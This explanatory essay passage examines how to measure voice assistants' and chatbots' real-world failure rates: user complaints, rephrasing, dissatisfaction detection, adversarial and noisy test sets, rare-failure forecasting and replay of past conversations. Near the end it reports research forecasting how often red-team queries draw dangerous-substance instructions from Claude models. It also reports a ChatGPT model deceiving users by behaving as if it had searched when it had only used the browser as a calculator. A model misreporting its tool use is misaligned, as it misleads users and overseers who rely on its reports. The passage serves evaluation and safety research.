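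GPT-2 was far smaller than the models in Alexa+ or Gemini, and See and Manning expected a much larger model to make very different errors, so the 53% figure is almost no evidence about current assistants. Customers' responses to errors may have changed less.

### Most errors drew no complaint

Only eight of the 53 replies with an error led the customer to express dissatisfaction in the next turn. Some customers helped the bot instead. One explained that "you pick things up and put them away", apparently after the bot failed to understand what cleaning a room involves.

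See and Manning used software to sort customers' utterances into eight types of dissatisfaction and estimated how often each occurred across the whole dataset. They also tested which errors made each type more likely, using about 100 extra examples per type. The last column lists the statistically significant links, two or three of which could be due to chance because they tested 56 combinations.

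| What the customer expresses | Example | Share of turns | Errors that made it more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to end the conversation | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% | Repetition |
| Confusion | "what do you mean" | 2.28% | Repetition, unclear replies |
| Offensive remarks | Sexual questions | 1.54% | Repetition |
| Wish to change the topic | "change the subject" | 0.59% | Repetition, unclear replies, insults |
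| Criticism | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% | Insults |
| Being misheard or ignored | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% | Hallucination, ignoring the customer |
| Objection on privacy grounds | "none of your business" | 0.11% | Repetition |
| Complaint about repetition | "you already said that" | 0.03% | Repetition, redundant questions |

The software detected complaints about mishearing in roughly one turn in 400, but the customer's utterance was unclear in about one turn in five. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the software probably missed some complaints and some unclear utterances were hesitations that the recogniser transcribed correctly. Even so, a company that relied on complaints would greatly underestimate how often the bot had to work with unclear input.

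Logical errors didn't make any type of dissatisfaction significantly more likely. See and Manning think this is because these errors usually occur in otherwise fine replies, so the conversation can continue. If this holds for assistants in general, complaints will mostly reveal clumsy behaviour like repetition, and a sensible-sounding reply based on a misunderstanding will go unnoticed.

Users also complained when the latest reply was fine. The annotator found no error in 28% of the turns that led to a complaint about repetition, perhaps because the user had in mind something the bot said in an earlier discussion. Some users objected to "What are you up to today?" and asked if the bot was spying on them. Users who had already expressed dissatisfaction without a proper response were more likely to be offensive later, even after a good reply.

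See and Manning then trained a model to predict whether a reply would cause dissatisfaction. In the sample of 100 turns, its predictions correlated modestly with whether the customer was already dissatisfied (0.26) and practically not at all with whether the reply contained an error (0.02). It had mostly learned to recognise annoyed customers. It was still somewhat useful for choosing between replies to the same customer, because the customer's mood was the same for each reply. In 270 cases, an evaluator preferred the model's top-ranked reply 46.3% of the time and a randomly chosen alternative 35.6% of the time. A signal from users can thus help a company improve a product even if it is a poor measure of how often the product fails.

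### Asking again as a sign of failure

Most requests to a voice assistant don't end with a rating, so a company needs some other sign of failure. *Large Scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), a paper on Amazon's research site, explains that business figures such as monthly users or conversations per user respond too slowly to show whether a recent update made things worse. It contrasts them with measures of users' experience, which count bad experiences such as requests the system couldn't handle.

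Rephrasing is an appealing sign of failure because it takes no extra effort from the user and appears within seconds. If someone says "play the new Adele album", hears the wrong singer, and says "no, play Adele, the latest one", the first request probably failed. Software can look for such pairs by checking whether two requests come close together and have similar wording, sound or apparent purpose. An interruption between them is further evidence that the first request failed.

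People sometimes make similar requests in a row when nothing has gone wrong, such as "turn on the kitchen light" and then "turn on the bedroom light". Many failures also don't lead to rephrasing. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again, and someone who loses patience may get up and use the light switch. If a timer is set for fifty minutes instead of fifteen, the user may not find out until dinner has burned, and by then nothing in the log connects the complaint to the request.

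Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and software counts a request as a failure when a similar one follows it. People rephrase 40 of the failed requests, and they follow 27 of the 900 successful ones with a similar request for other reasons. The software flags these 67 requests and misses the other 60 failures, so the measured failure rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 10%.

If the company then makes the assistant's wrong answers sound more convincing, and only 20 people rephrase, the measured rate drops to 4.7%, although the assistant still gets 100 requests wrong. This is a particular risk with generative dialogue models, which can phrase a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. In Bickmore and colleagues' experiment, people also seemed more willing to follow harmful advice when the assistant had repeated their question correctly.

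Conversation length is just as ambiguous. In Serban and colleagues' first test, the version trained on past ratings had the longest conversations, averaging 37.5 turns compared with 30.3 for the version that customers rated highest. The researchers suggest that some of the extra turns came from frustrated users repeating themselves in the hope of a better reply.

### Looking for dissatisfaction in the next message

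A more general approach is to search the user's next message for any sign of dissatisfaction. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) used patterns in users' behaviour to predict ratings from the 2018 Alexa Prize. Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and Purdue University worked on the same problem for chatbots based on language models in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024). They studied ChatGPT, Bing Copilot and customer service conversations, and found that people show satisfaction and dissatisfaction in many ways.

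Saito, Numaya and colleagues (*Beyond Fluent Responses*, 2026) tested how well software can detect users' dissatisfaction from text. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. These labels are better evidence than an outsider's guess, because outsiders often misjudge how a writer felt. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed a marked reply.

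Each method ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow an unsatisfying reply. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow an unsatisfying reply, averaged over every cut-off. A random ranking would score 17.8%. The table shows three of the methods.

| What the software read | BERT-small, trained on the labels | GPT-5.1, without examples | LOF, a search for unusual messages |
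|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

Saito and colleagues correctly conclude that users' messages contain clues to dissatisfaction, but even the best method did poorly. Roughly two-thirds of the messages it flagged would be false alarms. BERT-small, a small language model, scored almost as well from ChatGPT's reply alone as from the user's reaction to it, so it may mostly have been detecting the kinds of reply that tend to disappoint. The dataset is also small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

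LOF, which looks for messages that differ from the rest, barely beat chance with only the user's latest message, but scored 32.8% when it also had the previous one (last column). The previous message helped most with short messages, averaging 10 words, which tended to differ in style from what the same user had just written. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got a flowery paragraph, and answered only "SHORTER". Plenty of satisfied people ask for a shorter version, so the change from a full request to one word is more informative than the word itself.

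It isn't clear that this would work with voice assistants. These users typed, so they never had to repeat a sentence because the software misheard it. Requests to a voice assistant are also already short, as the Viola team found, which leaves less room for a sudden drop in length. When GPT-5.1 could also read ChatGPT's reply, it mistook a user who moved on to a different piece of code for a dissatisfied one. Changes of subject would probably cause more of these errors at home, where people often go straight from asking about the weather to setting a timer.

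An annoyed person may sound annoyed, which a transcript can't capture. Near the end of the Viola team's contest, Amazon began giving teams automatic scores for how satisfied, excited or positive a customer's voice sounded. Cho and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and customers' ratings, whether they used the average, the extremes or only the final turns. They had just 12 days of data, from a period when the bot hardly changed, so they could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the result doesn't support using tone of voice as a substitute for asking people.

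### What the logs leave out

All these methods start from something the assistant recorded. An accidental activation may leave a log entry that looks like an odd request, and users don't rate or rephrase it because they didn't mean to ask for anything. One way to measure accidental activations is to leave a speaker beside a television, play programmes that don't contain the wake word, and count how often the speaker activates. Converting the resulting rate per hour of television into a rate per household requires knowing how long people leave the television on, how far the speaker is from it, and how much they talk over it.

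The opposite failure, in which someone says "Alexa" and nothing happens, may leave no trace in the assistant's log. A separate recorder in the room would capture it, along with what people say to each other after a mistake. A remark such as "leave it, I'll do it myself" shows that a request failed even when the log shows only silence. However, the recorder would also intrude on the family's privacy by capturing their other conversations, and people who know they are being recorded may behave differently.

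Even where a log exists, a transcript can hide the most dangerous errors. Viola received text from Amazon's recogniser, and See and Manning's annotators judged whether that text made sense. One customer's plan to "maybe go to cost coat" contains an obvious error, probably for "Costco". If the recogniser had written "maybe go to the coast", the annotator would have marked the utterance as clear and the bot's question about beaches as a good reply.

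### Who can read the conversations

The Alexa Prize teams had unusually good access to customers' conversations, but only official team members could read them. See and Manning therefore couldn't hire outside annotators, and they weren't allowed to publish their dataset. The sample dialogues in the papers on Viola and Chirpy Cardinal are the teams' own conversations with their bots. Other researchers can examine Chirpy Cardinal's code, but they can't check whether they would have found errors in the same 53 replies.

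The teams also saw only the Alexa traffic that began with "let's chat". The company that runs an assistant can see much more, including how many requests people made, which ones the assistant failed to carry out, how often people cancelled an action straight away, and whether a software change improved any of this. The company may also be able to compare a transcript with the recording, if it still has the recording.

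Without those records, outsiders can't settle simple disputes, such as how rarely the contest chatbots gave abusive replies or why Alexa+ interrupted the story Christine Hosterman's daughter was telling.

A company could release useful figures without releasing anyone's conversations. It could draw a random sample of requests from customers who had agreed to have their recordings reviewed, have independent annotators listen to them, and publish the share that failed, broken down by type of request and cause. The sample would have to include requests that drew no complaint, because See and Manning found most of the errors there. For factual questions, the annotators would also need to look up the answer, since the customer's voice and next request would not show that a confident reply was wrong.

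## From failures in a test to failure rates in use

Without the companies' records, outsiders have to estimate an assistant's failure rate in use from tests. The estimate needs two quantities, and adversarial tests measure only one.

### A weighted average

Divide everything people say to an assistant into kinds of input, such as requests in a quiet room, requests over a running tap and requests that the speaker corrects halfway through. If $w_k$ is the share of requests that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is the share of those requests that fail, the failure rate in use is

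$$R = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

An adversarial test estimates $f_k$, the failure rate on input of kind $k$, for the kinds the tester chose. It gives no information about $w_k$, the share of real-world input that is of kind $k$, because the tester decided how many items of each kind to include.

Suppose assistant A fails on 2% of clean requests and 20% of noisy ones, while assistant B fails on 4% and 12%. The table shows their overall failure rates.

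| | Noisy requests | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 11% | 8% |
| Quiet household | 10% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Noisy household | 40% | 9.2% | 7.2% |

A's failure rate in the test is nearly three times its rate in the quiet household. The test also ranks B first, which is wrong for any household where fewer than one request in five is noisy.

If the tester reports the clean and noisy results separately, readers can easily correct for the test's mix by weighting each result by their own estimate of how common noise is in use. An uneven choice of test items is fine as long as the tester records it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, makes such a record a condition for trusting a score from selectively chosen items. It also warns that estimates become unstable when a few items carry very large weights. If a test contains only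 ten quiet requests, and quiet requests make up 90% of use, one failure among them raises the estimated failure rate by nine percentage points.

The kinds of request also have to be narrow enough. A 20% failure rate on "noisy" requests is an average over the noises the tester picked, so it could be far off for a home with a loud extractor fan, even if the tester has guessed the share of noisy requests correctly.

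### A thousand requests without a failure

If an assistant's true failure rate is $p$, its chance of passing 1,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If a voice assistant passes all 1,000 trials in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

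The trials also have to be independent. Playing 100 recordings ten times each gives much less information than playing 1,000 different ones, and testing 1,000 sentences from one speaker gives little information about how the assistant handles other people's accents.

More importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. If all 1,000 test requests were clean and 10% of real requests are noisy, the 0.3% limit applies only to the other 90%. In the worst case, every noisy request fails and the overall failure rate is about 10.3%.

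The same problem arises with kinds of input that nobody thought of. Alexa+, for example, read the dashes before quantities in a recipe as minus signs, and few testers would have included such a recipe. Such inputs make up an unknown share of requests and fail at an unknown rate, and adding more test items of familiar kinds doesn't help estimate either number.

### Items kept because a model failed

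Some test sets contain only items that a particular model got wrong, such as the paraphrases that Einolghozati and colleagues kept. Suppose two assistants each fail on 200 of 10,000 requests, and 50 of those failures are the same. If a tester keeps only the first assistant's 200 failures, the first assistant will score 0% on them and the second will score 75%, although they are equally reliable.

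Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to this method because it rewards models for being different without being better. It can also remove from the test the skills that the first model has, so a later model could lose those skills without losing any points. They would rather make conventional benchmarks harder, larger and more accurately labelled.

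Their main example was Dynabench, a platform where people write items to try to fool a model and find out immediately whether they succeeded. *Dynabench* (2021), published in the same month, anticipates some of Bowman and Dahl's objections, though it isn't a reply to them. It concedes that the method can produce unnatural data, and it recommends targeting several models and combining adversarial items with others, preferably natural ones, to cover both average and worst cases. Both papers agree on the underlying problem, which is that models scored nearly perfectly on older benchmarks but still made obvious mistakes.

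In Dynabench's first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the items fooled the model. The people who wrote the items were trying to fool it, so these percentages don't measure how often it would fail for people who want an answer.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objections in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Bowman is a co-author, so the paper isn't independent support for them. The team took four existing datasets and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, then repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

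The models' ranking also depended on which one had served as the filter, and that model usually fell several places. Stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the "failures" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Phang and colleagues had less data on items that people wrote to fool a model, but those items also seemed to lower the targeted model's score most.

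This kind of difficulty can disappear quickly. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe Swag, a filtered test of common sense. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

Bowman and Dahl seem right that a score on adversarial items is a poor measure of ability, and it is an even worse estimate of a failure rate. Adversarial items are still an efficient way to find faults, and a conventional benchmark doesn't give a failure rate in use either unless its items come from real use. Bowman and Dahl don't try to estimate that rate, because they want to measure general language understanding rather than the reliability of a product.

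### People adapt and products change

Even a random sample of real requests is limited because, as Bowman and Dahl point out, the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can do. The shares $w_k$ therefore depend partly on the failure rates $f_k$.

People in the noisy household may learn to turn off the tap before speaking, or stop asking for anything while it is running. If noisy requests fall from 40% to 10% of the total as a result, assistant A's failure rate falls from 9.2% to 3.8%, even though A hasn't improved. The figures also leave out people who give up on the assistant altogether. The Viola team suspected that its customers shortened their replies to be understood, but there is little direct evidence of how common such adaptation is. Simulated callers can't provide that evidence because they are more patient than most people.

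The reverse can happen too. If an update reduces A's failure rate on noisy requests from 20% to 12%, people in the quiet household may start talking to it while the tap is running. If noisy requests then rise from 10% to 40% of their total, the overall failure rate would go up from 3.8% to 6%, even though the assistant handles noisy requests better than before and quiet ones just as well.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. An update introduced the "stapp" error, for example, so no earlier test could have measured it. For a product that changes every few weeks, the most useful tests are easy to rerun after each update.

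### Artificial noise and natural noise

Noise added by software is a good substitute for natural noise only if systems that handle the added noise also handle natural noise.

For images, Taori and colleagues found that they often don't. They tested 204 image classifiers on altered pictures and on new, unaltered ones. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers first subtracted the accuracy that a model's ordinary score would predict:

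$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the harder test, and $\beta$ is the typical accuracy on the harder test for models with the same standard accuracy. A positive $\rho$ means the model is more accurate on the harder test than its standard accuracy would suggest.

On natural photographs collected to replicate the standard test, $\rho$ had a correlation of only 0.24 with $\rho$ on artificially corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones, and −0.05 with $\rho$ on adversarially changed pictures. These are averages over many kinds of alteration, and some kinds were better predictors than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports selections of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks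 do. For language, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment by Belinkov and Bisk on one-word substitutions, which also found limited transfer between artificial and natural errors.

The results for speech are more encouraging. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained recognisers of the same design on different data and tested them on CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in homes with distant microphones. None had trained on CHiME-6.

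| Training data | Word error rate on home conversations |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 79.6% |
| Telephone conversations | 67.0% |
| Several public datasets combined | 56.9% |
| The same, with artificial noise and echo added | 51.7% |

The recogniser trained on audiobooks had a word error rate of 2.7% on other clean audiobook recordings, so a good score on clean speech did not guarantee a good score on other speech. Adding artificial noise and echo to the training data improved recognition in real homes, but combining more varied speech helped about twice as much. Taori and colleagues likewise found that only larger and more varied training data improved robustness on several of their natural tests.

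Likhomanenko and colleagues also report that average performance across enough different benchmarks predicted performance on real noisy recordings well. Their table shows that training on artificial noise helps, but this doesn't prove that a test with artificial noise would rank recognisers correctly.

In *FFASR* (2026), Saini, Bezzam and colleagues compared artificial and real echo more directly. They combined clean recordings with echo measured in an office and, separately, with echo from a computer simulation of the same office. Across 15 recognisers, the average word error rate was 29.0% with the measured echo and 27.7% with the simulated echo. The difference for any one recogniser was at most 2.8 percentage points.

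Simulated echo therefore seems to be a good substitute for measured echo, at least in that office. Most of the researchers work at an acoustic simulation company, so an independent replication would be useful. The speech was also unusually tidy. Fifteen people read sentences aloud in an echo-free room, and an annotator discarded 26% of the recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations and other defects, many of which an assistant has to handle in real use.

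Echo follows known physical laws, so it may be easier to simulate than other difficulties, such as people changing their minds mid-sentence. Simulated recognition errors, for example, did about as much damage as real ones but affected different words. Adversarial changes, which an algorithm searches for, are even less representative. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), they made recognisers invent more text than natural differences between recordings did, while random changes such as white noise had a more moderate effect.

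### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that produces no failures can still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these to predict failures that would appear only on a much larger scale. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the paper estimates the probability that each query produces a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. A few queries usually account for most of the risk.

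The forecast concerns how the riskiest query gets worse as the number of queries grows. For a query with failure probability $p$, Jones and colleagues define a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they find that for large $n$, roughly,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then extends the line. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 fails once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The formula predicts that the riskiest in 10,000 will fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

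Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances from several Claude models. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would produce such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. Underestimating the probability is the worse error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

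The method assumes that the small test and later use draw on the same mix of queries. That held here because a language model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same prompt, but a household's requests change with the season and the age of the children. The method also depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can make its estimate inaccurate. Voice assistant testers could still use it by playing each recording many times with slight changes in volume or position and looking for requests that fail once in a few hundred plays.

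### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get a realistic mix of inputs is to use past requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with typed ChatGPT conversations. They took a random sample of conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the team measured how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occurred in actual use.

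The comparison is directly relevant to the dispute over selected test items because OpenAI also had a test made of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the selected prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. This comparison covers only types of forbidden content, for which both methods gave predictions.

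Replay compared less well with a very simple baseline, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better where rates changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. Still, a retrospective replay would have exposed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, although nobody had thought to test for it.

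Replay depends on future users asking for the same sorts of things as past ones, on the automatic checker being accurate, and on the simulated product working like the real one. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's period of use than between successive models, though OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during those periods. A forecast can therefore go out of date before a new model is released.

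Replaying past conversations can still miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations, then using the weighted average again to correct for the uneven sample. This method can't reveal failures that depend on a feature past users never had.

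Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A similar collection for voice assistants would need recordings as well as transcripts.

Replaying speech would also be harder. If the old assistant interrupted someone and they started again, the recording contains a restart that the new assistant might not have caused. Requests that control devices need a simulated home, so that a test doesn't unlock anyone's door.
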